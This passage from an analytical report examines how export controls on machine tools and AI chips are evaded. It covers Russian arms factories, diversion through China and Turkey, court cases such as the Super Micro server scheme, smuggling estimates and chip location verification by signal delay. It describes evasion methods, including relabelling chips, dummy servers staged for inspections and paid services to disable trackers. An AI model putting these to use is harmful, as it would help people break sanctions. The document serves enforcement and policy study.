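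Each entry has a document, photograph or video, and about a third include a serial number. For example, the agency spotted Japanese Okuma machines near rows of finished firearms in a 2017 video of the Kalashnikov factory.

StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025), written by Ukrainian analysts, estimates that more than 80% of the machines reached their factories before the invasion. The analysts inferred this from the dates of the videos, leasing contracts and procurement papers in the database. A dated video shows only that a machine had arrived by that date. The 2017 footage therefore proves that the Okuma machines arrived before the invasion, but a machine in a 2024 video could have arrived before or after it.

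The database probably also overrepresents old machines, because Russian factories had little reason to hide foreign equipment before 2022. In some promotional videos from 2024, the makers' logos are blurred or covered with paper. The 80% is best read as a share of the machines Ukraine has found, which may differ from the share in use. VSquare says the same 1,400 machines have been sent to Russia since February 2022, but that doesn't fit the dates of the evidence.

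Other records support the view that Russia stocked up early. CORRECTIV, a European newsroom, examined 861,882 Russian import records from 2019 to March 2022 and found over 28,000 shipments that very likely contained goods with both civilian and military uses. According to Kyiv Post, one plant that makes armoured vehicles and engines has more than 260 pieces of Western equipment, all bought before 2022.

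Relocation locks would not have stopped machines that went openly to the factories where they still stand.

### Why the import totals disagree

Published figures for Russia's imports of CNC machine tools since 2021 range from $68 million to $18.2 billion, mostly because people count different things.

The largest figure, $18.2 billion, comes from the Economic Security Council of Ukraine, a research group that analysed customs data for January 2023 to July 2024. Moiseienko's *The Billion-Dollar Supply Chain Behind Russia's Weapons-Making Machines* reports that this figure covers machines, components and consumables such as cutting tools, and that machines make up less than a quarter of it. The smallest figure comes from the Russian investigative outlet IStories, which counted machines and parts for 2023 alone. Euromaidan Press' *Istories* notes that the true figure is probably much higher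 because some papers were incomplete and some imports were misclassified. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites a count of machines only, more than 15,000 between January 2021 and July 2023. The Insider's *Tightening loopholes* gives totals for all industrial goods.

| Source of the figure | Period | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euromaidan Press | 2023 | CNC machines and parts | at least $68 million |
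| Business & Human Rights Resource Centre | January 2021 to July 2023 | CNC machines | $1.42 billion |
| Moiseienko | January 2023 to July 2024 | CNC machines | over $4 billion |
| Moiseienko | January 2023 to July 2024 | Components | over $12.8 billion |
| Moiseienko | January 2023 to July 2024 | Consumables | almost $1.2 billion |
| The Insider | 2023 | All industrial goods | over $11 billion |
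| The Insider | 2024 | All industrial goods | $7.7 billion |

The $18.2 billion figure looks too high. If Russia's 2024 imports arrived evenly through the year, The Insider's figures imply about $15.5 billion for all industrial goods, including aircraft engines and electronics, over the same nineteen months. The most likely reason is that the customs codes for components also cover parts for other equipment. The IStories figure is certainly too low, since a single Japanese brand accounted for more than $50 million in 2023.

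For machines alone, the two remaining counts average about $46 million and $210 million a month. The lower one includes a year before the invasion, so wartime buying could explain part of the difference. Nobody has published a figure that separates machines precise enough to be on a control list from the rest.

C4ADS's *War Machine* (2024) traces individual supply chains instead of adding up totals. Maggard searched Russian import records for machine tools shipped after the invasion, then checked the importers' tax numbers against government contracts to find which importers supplied arms makers. He also used factory videos to look for the shipments that might have brought the machines shown. He acknowledges that he could mostly see only the last leg of each journey and that smugglers don't declare their goods. Some declarations may also be false. In August 2025, one Russian supplier warned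 a customer that it might change the names of machines in shipping papers to mislead foreign export-control officials.

In one of Maggard's examples, customs records suggest that a five-axis Hermle machining centre reached Moscow through Turkey. In June 2023 a Turkish company imported the machine from a German manufacturer of packaging machines for €124,500. A week later an affiliated company exported a five-axis machine of nearly the same weight to a buyer in Moscow, although Turkish records gave its destination as Kazakhstan. In July the Moscow buyer declared a Hermle machine valued at about $673,000. The records probably describe the same machine, but this is not certain because the three recorded weights differ by up to half a tonne. Relocation locks are intended to counter this kind of resale, but the customs records do not show whether the machine had one.

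### Tsugami's missing lathes

The best-documented diversion of a single brand involves Tsugami, a Japanese maker of precision lathes. Russian customs recorded $2.5 million of its machines and parts in 2021 and $62 million in 2024, according to The Insider's *Yen don't stink*. StateWatch's *“Lost” Machines* (2025) gives nearly the same figures.

The Insider has published two growth rates for these years, 24-fold and 150-fold. The 24-fold rate matches the customs totals, while the 150-fold rate seems to cover only shipments through China. Those shipments were very small in 2021 because Russian buyers then got most of their Tsugami machines through Japanese traders. C4ADS found that a Japanese trading house sent 74% of the Tsugami products that AMG, a Moscow distributor, imported before Japan tightened its controls in March 2022. By the end of 2023, more than 80% came from two other firms, ELE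 Technology in China and Amegino in the United Arab Emirates.

ELE appeared in April 2022, two months after the invasion. In 2024 it shipped $49 million of Tsugami lathes and components to Russia before the United States sanctioned it in October. AMG bought nearly 90% of Russia's Tsugami imports that year, although it had been under American sanctions since November 2023. ELE describes itself on its website as a dealer in used machines, but only 4 of the 206 Tsugami shipments in 2024 were marked as used. Almost all of the lathes were therefore new, and had probably never been installed in a Chinese factory.

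METI investigated after a warning from Ukraine. In August 2025 Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, announced that the investigation had found more than 300 Tsugami machines missing after their sale to seven Chinese companies and had traced about 30 of them to Russia. He expected the rest of the missing lathes to turn up there too. *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms* (Prots, 2025) reports that METI ordered Tsugami to end its contracts with the intermediaries and stop supporting its machines in Russia.

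The 300 missing lathes are unlikely to be all the Tsugami machines that reached Russia. Russia's Tsugami imports in 2023 and 2024 came to about $112 million. If the 300 lathes accounted for the whole sum, each would have cost more than $370,000, including parts. But 300 lathes are a tiny share of the 100,000 or more that Tsugami has in China, so even a careful maker might have overlooked them.

Russian arms factories could get more machine tools without much difficulty. StateWatch's reporters wrote to a Chinese distributor, posing as managers of a Russian company that made radar components for the state. A manager at the distributor first replied that Tsugami machines could not go to Russia at present, then said the firm had to make sure they were delivered safely. The distributor later decided not to supply machines built in Japan, but it offered any model from Tsugami's Chinese subsidiary,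 sent a catalogue and asked nothing about the buyer.

Nobody has said publicly whether any of these lathes had a relocation lock. According to Prots, METI wanted Tsugami to withdraw support because the machines "cannot be remotely disabled". Militarnyi's *Japan Exposes Scheme to Supply Tsugami Machines to Russian Military-Industrial Complex* covers the same announcement without that remark. Even if the remark is accurate, it doesn't rule out relocation locks, which need no remote connection. But it does suggest that the 30 traced machines had no working locks, because if locks had already stopped them, METI could have told Tsugami to withhold the unlock codes.

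Since 2014, METI's rules have required a lock on listed machines sold from a dealer's stock in China, which makes this harder to interpret. The missing lathes may have been too imprecise to be listed, may have come from the Chinese factory, may have gone to named customers under an ordinary pledge, or may have had locks that somebody released or removed. METI and Tsugami could find out by looking up 30 serial numbers. Tsugami did not reply to The Insider's questions, and METI said only that it was working to identify the intermediaries and that it gave Japanese firms with factories in China information on export controls.

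### Routes on which no lock would trip

A machine can also reach a Russian arms factory without any need to defeat a lock, because the rules never required one.

Many of the machines Russia buys are probably too ordinary to be on a control list. Of the 15,000 imported between 2021 and mid-2023, about four in five cost less than $100,000. Machines from EU manufacturers cost roughly $40,000 on average, according to Moiseienko's figures. Price is only a rough guide to precision, but few cheap machines are likely to meet Wassenaar's limits for repeatability, which are about a micrometre. Sanctions on Russia cover many more machines than the lists do. C4ADS notes that EU rules apply to the transfer of most, if not all, CNC machine tools to Russia, so a lathe can be illegal to send there and still be exempt from any lock rule based on the lists.

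Production in a third country creates a similar gap. DN Solutions, a South Korean maker formerly called Doosan Machine Tools, owns a factory in Yantai, China. Between March and July 2023, Russian customs released 23 shipments of machines from that factory to a Moscow distributor, SFT, and its affiliates. By then, SFT had made 192 transactions with two companies that make the Lancet attack drone. South Korea tightened its export controls in April 2023. A rule requiring locks on machines exported from South Korea would not by itself have covered machines made in Yantai.

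The same distributor also bought used machines. C4ADS counted 259 shipments of DN Solutions and Doosan machines from a Hong Kong firm to SFT and its affiliates between the invasion and November 2023, and 242 of them contained used products. Locks could matter a great deal in this trade, but only if manufacturers had installed them at the factory, often years earlier.

A controller can be shipped separately from the machine it will run. *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia*, by Steblivskyi and Liemienov, explains that Siemens of Germany and Fanuc of Japan can legally sell controllers to Chinese machine builders with civilian customers. The builder fits the controller to a Chinese body and sells the result as a Chinese product. Steblivskyi and Liemienov studied Promoil, a Russian distributor that lists arms companies among its customers and sells machines under two brand names hardly known outside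 Russia. They compared videos with manufacturers' pictures and identified the real makers as two Chinese firms, Neway and Taikan, and Akira Seiki of Taiwan. Nearly every machine in Promoil's February 2025 catalogue came with a Fanuc or Siemens controller.

Reports from later in 2026 support this. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s War Machine Has a Western Technology Problem China Still Can’t Solve* describes a machine with a Fanuc controller that a Chinese maker, sanctioned by the EU in 2024, showed at a Moscow trade fair. How and when the maker got the controller is unknown, and the purchase may have predated the sanctions. The Insider's *German firm Priminer supplied CNC machines to Russian arms manufacturers despite sanctions* (2026) summarises an investigation by Die Zeit, which obtained internal documents showing that many of the machines Priminer, a German-Chinese company, sold to Russia had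 Siemens controllers.

A controller maker such as Siemens or Fanuc could in principle add its own lock. A motion sensor would be little use, because the controller still has to be shipped to a machine builder and then to a customer. A renewable deadline like the one in Taiwan's software design would work better, but the Chinese builder would probably request each renewal, so the controller maker would need a way to check the machine's location without relying on what the builder reports.

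These gaps matter because China accounted for 80 to 90% of Russia's machine-tool imports in 2023 and 2024, according to an Economic Security Council of Ukraine figure cited by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Russia's direct imports of industrial goods from countries that strictly enforce sanctions had fallen below $200 million by 2024. METI told The Insider that Japanese equipment does not go directly to Russia. Even so, Japanese lathes could still arrive through China, so a fall in direct exports shows little about whether Russia is getting the machines.

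Metalworking machinery also reaches Russia through Turkey. Yurchenko and Bodrero (2026) found in *EU Citizen's Company Sent Sanctioned Equipment to Russian Defense Firms* that a Turkish company sent more than $5 million of European metalworking machinery to two Russian metal producers in 2023 and 2024.

### DMG Mori's factory in Ulyanovsk

DMG Mori, a German-Japanese group, made more of the machines in Ukraine's database than any other company. It also had a factory in Ulyanovsk, Russia. The company says it stopped production there after the invasion and preserved the plant to keep the Russian state from getting its technology. In February 2024 President Putin transferred the plant to a federal property agency.

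In autumn 2023 an internal investigation at DMG Mori found that the group's remaining employees in Russia had sold 122 Russian-built machines without their managers' knowledge. DMG Mori (2024) says it identified three of the buyers, all civilian companies. Agentstvo's *One of the world's largest machine tool manufacturers might have been supplying* (2024) disputes the company's account of its exit from Russia, citing documents that indicate sales of Russian-assembled machines continued.

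On either account, a relocation lock would have been weak protection, because the machines were already in Russia and the people selling them worked for the maker. If the machines had locks, their effectiveness would have depended on whether those employees could get codes without approval from Germany or Japan. DMG Mori has not said whether they could. The Toshiba-Kongsberg case had a similar weakness, although there the companies' own managers were responsible for the deal.

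DMG Mori has committed to locks more clearly than any other maker since the invasion. C4ADS reports that in May 2023 the company announced plans to ask customers to install a "remote management system" that could turn a machine off if somebody moved or dismantled it. In August 2024 the company said it was fitting more devices to prevent unauthorised use of machines that had been moved without permission, and was checking customers when they asked for service or parts. It gave no numbers and did not say whether it was adding the devices to machines it had already sold.

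The Ulyanovsk plant is working again. It produced its first CNC machine under state ownership in 2024 and has since exhibited copies of two DMG Mori models. Locks on machines don't prevent copying, and they offer no protection once a government has taken over the factory that makes the machines.

### New controllers for old machines

The copies shown in Moscow in May 2026 carried the markings of a Russian controller. Its manufacturer belongs to Almaz-Antey, the state group that builds Russia's air-defence missiles.

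Internal documents that Steblivskyi and Liemienov obtained show that Almaz-Antey companies are developing spare parts for Western machine tools already in Russian arms plants. The companies also plan to replace the machines' controllers, and the documents discuss substitutes for a widely used Siemens model. The immediate purpose is to keep the machines working without Western suppliers, but successfully replacing the controllers would also remove any locks that act through them.

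The documents describe plans and development, but do not show how many machines have new controllers or how accurately these machines cut afterwards. Russian factories seem to have doubts, since Promoil's customers said they preferred Fanuc because their operators already knew it. Replacing a controller also requires specialists, and the machine makes nothing while they work. That might be too expensive for a smuggler with one stolen lathe, but a state with thousands of ageing machines has good reason to pay for a design once and reuse it.

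The other way to stop machines already installed is to refuse spare parts and service. In 2022 Kalashnikov complained of difficulties with supplies and maintenance, and it has since expanded its own production of machine tools. A leaked document suggests that it also found outside help. Yurchenko (2026), in *Investigation*, describes contracts, active from 2024 to late 2025, between 87 Russian firms and Galika-Service, the Russian arm of a Swiss company. The contracts were worth nearly $3 million. Of the 87 firms, 51 were in the defence sector, and Kalashnikov was the largest customer, at almost $800,000. Customs data show how Galika's network imported the Western parts in defiance of sanctions.

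So withdrawing official support made maintenance harder, and probably more expensive, but it did not stop these factories. Maggard told Yurchenko that the EU should target the consumables that keep existing machines running. Consumables are a useful target because factories have to keep buying them, much as a chip's owner would have to keep renewing its operating licence. Unlike a licence renewal, which only the keyholder can issue, a part can come from any dealer who has one in stock.

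### Ukraine's call for trackers, and the replies

When GUR launched its database in August 2024, it asked governments to require manufacturers to install GPS trackers and remote-control systems. Manufacturers would use the trackers to check on end users and the remote controls to shut down machines after a violation. GUR also asked for inspections wherever a machine was installed, which staff would carry out during repairs or software updates. UNITED24 Media reports that the agency later repeated its request for continuous tracking. Euromaidan Press' *German, Japanese, and Swiss machines are inside Russia’s missile factories* quotes GUR asking for limits on parts, fluids and software, and for controls on second-hand sales.

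The proposal goes well beyond a relocation lock, because the maker would know where the machine was and could stop it at any time. The maker could therefore stop a machine that had never moved if its owner started making missiles. But honest factories would be exposed to mistakes by the maker, and to anyone who gained control of the maker's system. The agency did not explain how a tracker should work inside a metal-roofed workshop, or what should happen to a machine that stopped reporting. If the machine kept running, its owner could disconnect the tracker without consequence, but if it shut down, a failed connection would stop production at an innocent factory.

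No government appears to have adopted the requirement. Apart from DMG Mori, the makers that replied to journalists and campaigners mostly described checks on customers. Sodick, a Japanese maker, told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that it investigates each buyer before a sale. Siemens said it had delivered no sanctioned goods to Russia and would investigate any sign of evasion, but could not always rule out goods arriving there without its knowledge. Fanuc said in 2025 it would stop working with any partner confirmed to have supplied Russia.

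Dmitry Kostin, a reseller, sent machine components from his German company to his own firm in St Petersburg. He told IStories that it didn't bother him if his products ended up in arms factories (*How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped*, 2024).

### Whether a lock has stopped a machine in Russia

There is no publicly documented case of a manufacturer remotely disabling a machine tool in a Russian arms factory, or of a relocation lock stopping one from working there, and the closest thing to evidence comes from a salesman.

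Some Western machine tools need an activation key, which the maker issues after delivery, and some carry GPS trackers. An IStories reporter posed as a customer of Dalkos, a Russian supplier whose clients included makers of tanks and drones. A Dalkos employee told the reporter that the company arranged for a firm in a neighbouring country to appear as the buyer, and that the maker might or might not believe this. If Dalkos learned that a machine had a tracker that would reveal the journey to Russia and so prevent activation, it would immediately tell the customer that it couldn't deliver.

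This suggests that tracking combined with activation deters at least one supplier. The evidence is a sales conversation rather than a record of refused orders, but the employee had little reason to invent a limit on what he could sell. Customs data could never provide this evidence in favour of locks, because they don't include machines that nobody dares to order.

The same employee said that very rich customers had found specialists who could disable trackers. The reporter then found a company that offered to do this for $5,600 to $11,200. The higher price is about 1.3% of the $845,200 declared for one Hermle machining centre that reached Moscow in 2023. The reporter didn't buy the service, so there is no proof that it worked or that a machine could still get an activation key afterwards. Militarnyi's *Blood on the Blueprints* makes the broader claim that Russians switch off trackers and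 break access codes, but gives no model, factory or date.

A Russian dealer in Siemens design software told IStories that it still had perpetual licences to sell, and that Siemens could not disable them because the program worked without any outside connection. The dealer later told the outlet that it had stopped selling licensed copies in 2022. If the dealer described the software correctly, Siemens gave up control of each licence when it was sold.

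### What serial numbers could reveal

C4ADS treats the continuing flow of used machines into Russia as a sign that many makers don't install locks at the factory. That may well be true, but the flow would look the same if someone was releasing or removing the locks. Customs records do not show whether a machine ran after it crossed the border. Videos are less likely to show a machine that a lock has stopped, because factories like to film machines that work.

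It is not known which machines had locks, but their makers should be able to supply this information. Ukraine's database of 1,400 machines gives serial numbers for more than 450, about a third. Each maker could look up those numbers in its factory records to see which machines had locks, then compare the result with its sales of the same models.

Suppose a maker sold 1,000 lathes of one model to China, 400 with locks and 600 without, and 100 of them later turned up in Russia. If locks made no difference, about 40 of those 100 should have them. If only 10 had locks, 2.5% of the locked lathes had been diverted and 15% of the unlocked ones, a sixfold difference. If 40 had locks, the locks had apparently not deterred anyone, and the maker would want to know whether it had issued codes for those machines.

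Such a comparison could still mislead. Makers may fit locks mainly on sales they consider risky, which would make locks look less effective than they are. Some locked lathes might also be standing unused in Russian warehouses, and because factory videos show few idle machines, locks would look better at preventing diversion than they are. The comparison would also have to leave out machines built before their maker began fitting locks, which may be most of the database. Even so, a few hundred checked serial numbers would be better evidence about relocation locks than the import totals.

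## How AI chips are smuggled: court cases and estimates

American prosecutors have documented chip smuggling in more detail than anyone has documented the machine tools in Russian arms factories, because they can obtain private messages, bank transfers and camera footage. Two of the men named below, Ting-Wei Sun and Alan Hao Hsu, have pleaded guilty, but the allegations against the others are still unproven. Hardly anyone disputes that smuggling happens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

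### The Super Micro case

The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, a California company. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Sun, a contractor they call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant and says the men deceived it.

The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use. Allegedly, Super Micro then sent the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, to Taiwan and then to Company-1, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers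 to China* (2026), the servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Press reports often mistake this for the amount smuggled. Prosecutors gave a figure only for the servers that went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million. But according to the indictment, as noted in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, "most" of Company-1's servers went to China. If that is right, the total smuggled was probably above $1.25 billion.

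Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court has moved his trial to March 2027. Chang is still at large. In Taiwan, prosecutors indicted nine people in August over forged papers for server exports, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

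On 8 December, the US Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a new indictment that added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, and linked the case to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), prosecutors say Super Micro stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025 for compliance reasons. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company. Shao is also at large. Megaspeed has said it runs a lawful business and is conducting an internal inquiry.

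### Dummy servers

Super Micro's compliance staff were suspicious well before the arrests. As Company-1's orders grew, the staff held up shipments and began audits. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

The defendants also allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of machines that had already gone to China. They used some for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025 and again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and moving them onto the dummies and their boxes. According to the indictment, as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme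 to divert AI servers* (2026), Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer.

Counting boxes and reading stickers checked only things that a smuggler could copy. An inspector who chose a few servers and switched them on would have exposed the dummies without any new technology. Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of its identity, would also catch a working server that carried another server's sticker. Neither method helps if the owner keeps the inspector away from the equipment. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed because Megaspeed would not open some boxes, according to a headline about Huang's testimony linked in Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026).

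### Relabelled chips, a sham estate agency and a failed order

In Texas, Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Hsu and others falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them, and that more than $50 million came from China to help fund the scheme. The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 2026.

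Epoch AI, citing the plea agreement, reports that 1,776 chips are believed to have reached China. Its figures for two other cases imply a price of about $25,000 per chip, so $160 million would buy about 6,400. The rest may have gone elsewhere, or authorities may have stopped them.

Prosecutors charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in the same investigation. Gong's associates allegedly bought chips through front buyers who said the chips were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. In American warehouses, workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. After authorities detained some of the equipment, Yuan allegedly discussed what story would get it released.

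Four people charged in Florida in November 2025 allegedly used Janford Realtor, a company that never dealt in property, to export AI chips to China. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) says they sent 400 older A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Investigators stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100 chips and one of 50 H200 chips.

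Ordinary checks by the seller stopped another scheme before anything shipped. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, allegedly acting for a Thai company, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million and certified that they were not going to China. He later paid more than $20 million. The seller became suspicious when he asked it to copy two associates on a compliance email, because one ran a firm based in China and nobody from the Thai company was included. The chipmaker then could not verify the user in Thailand. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, the sale fell through, as did a second order for 500 servers. Prosecutors brought charges in March 2026.

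The most recent separate arrest was of Greg Lui, who owns the Californian company Earthmade Computer and is accused of smuggling servers. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) values the servers at more than $300 million. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) dates the exports to 2023 and 2024. According to Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026), the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork.

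### When a truthful location report would have helped

All five cases involve a false declaration at sale or export. The Super Micro case also looks like resale after delivery, but prosecutors say Company-1 was part of the scheme from the start. Nobody is accused of defeating a lock or a location check on a chip. Smuggling cases about Nvidia's products would not normally show buyers turning to another supplier, but *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Locks on Nvidia's chips would not have affected those chips.

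The table assumes that a chip reports its true location once it is running, and that whoever receives the report knows where the chip should be.

| Case | When a truthful report would have exposed it |
|---|---|
| Super Micro | First check after the servers were running in China |
| Hsu, Gong and Yuan | First check in China, if chips sold inside the US had the feature |
| Janford Realtor | Same |
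| Thai orders | Never, because nothing shipped |
| Lui | First check in China, possibly two years before his arrest |

A rule that covered only exported chips could miss the second and third cases, because some of the buyers presented themselves as American customers. To cover such sales, makers would have to build the feature into every chip, or sellers would have to treat domestic sales as possible exports.

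Smugglers would presumably also stop a chip from reporting at all. Company-1 could plausibly have explained the silence, since its servers were supposedly in storage. CSIS notes that even large cloud companies seldom run all their chips at once, so a missing signal does not prove diversion. A reporting deadline would help. If every chip had to report within 90 days, servers that left for China by mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by mid-August, four months before the Commerce inspection. Company-1 would then have had to produce chips that could report, which dummies could not do.

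Who receives the location report also matters. In the Toshiba-Kongsberg case, a lock would have failed because the people who held the codes took part in the sale. Liaw and Chang worked for the server manufacturer, so a report sent directly to Nvidia or the Commerce Department would have bypassed them.

Smugglers can afford to look for ways around a location check. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, the markup on $510 million worth of servers would be $255 million to $510 million.

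### Trackers hidden in shipments

American authorities have secretly put location trackers in some chip shipments that they thought likely to end up in China, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by Nation Thailand, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves.

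Resellers knew to look for trackers, and one source had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing them from Dell and Super Micro servers. Reuters could not find out how often authorities used trackers or when they started, and there is no public account of what authorities learned from them. The Justice Department does not mention trackers in its announcements of the March Super Micro charges or of the Texas, Florida and Thai cases. Investigators may prefer to keep successful uses secret.

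A tracker can follow a server through a lorry or warehouse even when the server is switched off and its chips cannot respond to a ping. But a smuggler can throw the tracker away without reducing the server's value, while a check built into the chip is harder to remove.

### How many chips have reached China

Estimates of the total are either in chips or in "H100-equivalents", which express computing power as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's case figures imply that one B200 counts as about two and a half H100s. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, and all the figures come from Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison.

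| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

CNAS (2025) says it extrapolated its figure from known cases rather than adding up confirmed ones. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, projected the CNAS figure through 2025. Epoch AI dates that projection to April 2025, and if that date is right, much of it was a forecast.

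Epoch AI blended two estimates. One starts from the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted or went missing, discounts them for doubtful allegations, and then scales up for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI considered detection rates from 10% to 80%, with 25% in the middle, and this range accounts for most of the width of its answer. For example, if 150,000 of the reported H100-equivalents really reached China, the total smuggled would be 187,500 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%.

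The middle rate draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chips. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000, so a detection rate of 25% implies undetected smuggling equal to about six more schemes of that size. That is possible, and the charges against Lui became public after the estimate. But his alleged exports, at $300 million, were only an eighth of Super Micro's sales to Company-1. Jeffrey Kessler, the US export-control chief, has said he worries that the smuggling officials catch is "just the tip of the iceberg", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

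The Megaspeed figure is especially weak. According to press reports, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia counted about 86,000 at its sites. The remaining chips, roughly 50,000, could be in China, in storage or with another lawful owner. Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence of Megaspeed diverting chips. Epoch AI also treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as separate cases with different suppliers. If Liaw supplied Megaspeed too, as the December indictment alleges, some servers may be in both totals or in neither.

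The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. If 75 sellers each sold 1,500 chips a year, and sellers like these handled 82% of the trade, the total would be about 137,000 chips. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 sellers and spoke to 25 of them, while the New York Times found nearly 100 and spoke to 11. Sellers may exaggerate, or several may offer the same chips.

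The estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI's two-year total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 47% higher in computing power, because Epoch AI assumes a larger share of newer chips. Their broad agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk's estimate and half of Epoch AI's method both build on CNAS's work.

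CSIS gives a still larger figure of over a million downgraded Nvidia chips reaching China through grey markets, but it probably mistook legal trade for smuggling. Nvidia designed such chips to sell in China, and Epoch AI counts almost $18 billion of legal imports of one model, the H20.

### Computing rented abroad

These smuggling estimates exclude chips in other countries that Chinese customers use over the internet. Epoch AI says American export controls generally allow such remote use, subject to limits on how customers use the chips and checks against sanctions lists. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, mostly from domestic companies and chips abroad.

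A location check would not expose this use, because the chip is where it should be. As CSIS points out, either an American university or a Chinese military contractor could be using a chip in Singapore. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites would all pass a location check, whoever was renting them. Somebody would have to examine the cloud company's records to find a forbidden customer.

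If location checks made smuggling harder, some Chinese buyers would probably rent chips from cloud companies instead. Governments would have more control over rented chips than smuggled ones, because they can order a cloud company to cut off a customer but cannot easily reach a server in China.

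## Tests of locating a chip by signal delay

Accurate location reports would have exposed several of the smuggling schemes, but anyone holding a smuggled chip has good reason to falsify its location. Delay-based location verification therefore uses a measurement instead of the holder's report. A landmark server at a known place times the chip's reply to a message, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

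Researchers first used this technique to locate ordinary computers on the internet and to check where cloud companies kept their customers' data. Brass and Aarne proposed it for AI chips in 2024 in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Developers have since tried parts of the method on real hardware, and Nvidia has reportedly built it into software for its customers. However, no one appears to have published a test of the whole method on many chips.

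### From a reply time to a distance

The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that the server has never used before. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it cannot reveal, and sends the signature back. The server notes when the reply arrives and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip. If the server reused old numbers, a smuggler could record the chip's answers and play them back from a computer next to the landmark. Without the signature, any nearby computer could answer in the chip's place.

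The greatest possible distance follows from the time:

*d* ≤ *v*(*t* − *p*)/2

Here *d* is the distance between the server and the chip, *t* is the round-trip time, *p* is the known minimum time the chip needs to process the challenge, and *v* is the signal's speed. Light travels 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back.

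Suppose an owner says a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark server there receives the chip's reply after 4 milliseconds. With *p* set to zero, the chip is at most 300 × 4 / 2 = 600 km from the server if the signal travels at light speed in a vacuum, or about 400 km if it travels through fibre. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. It could still be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away.

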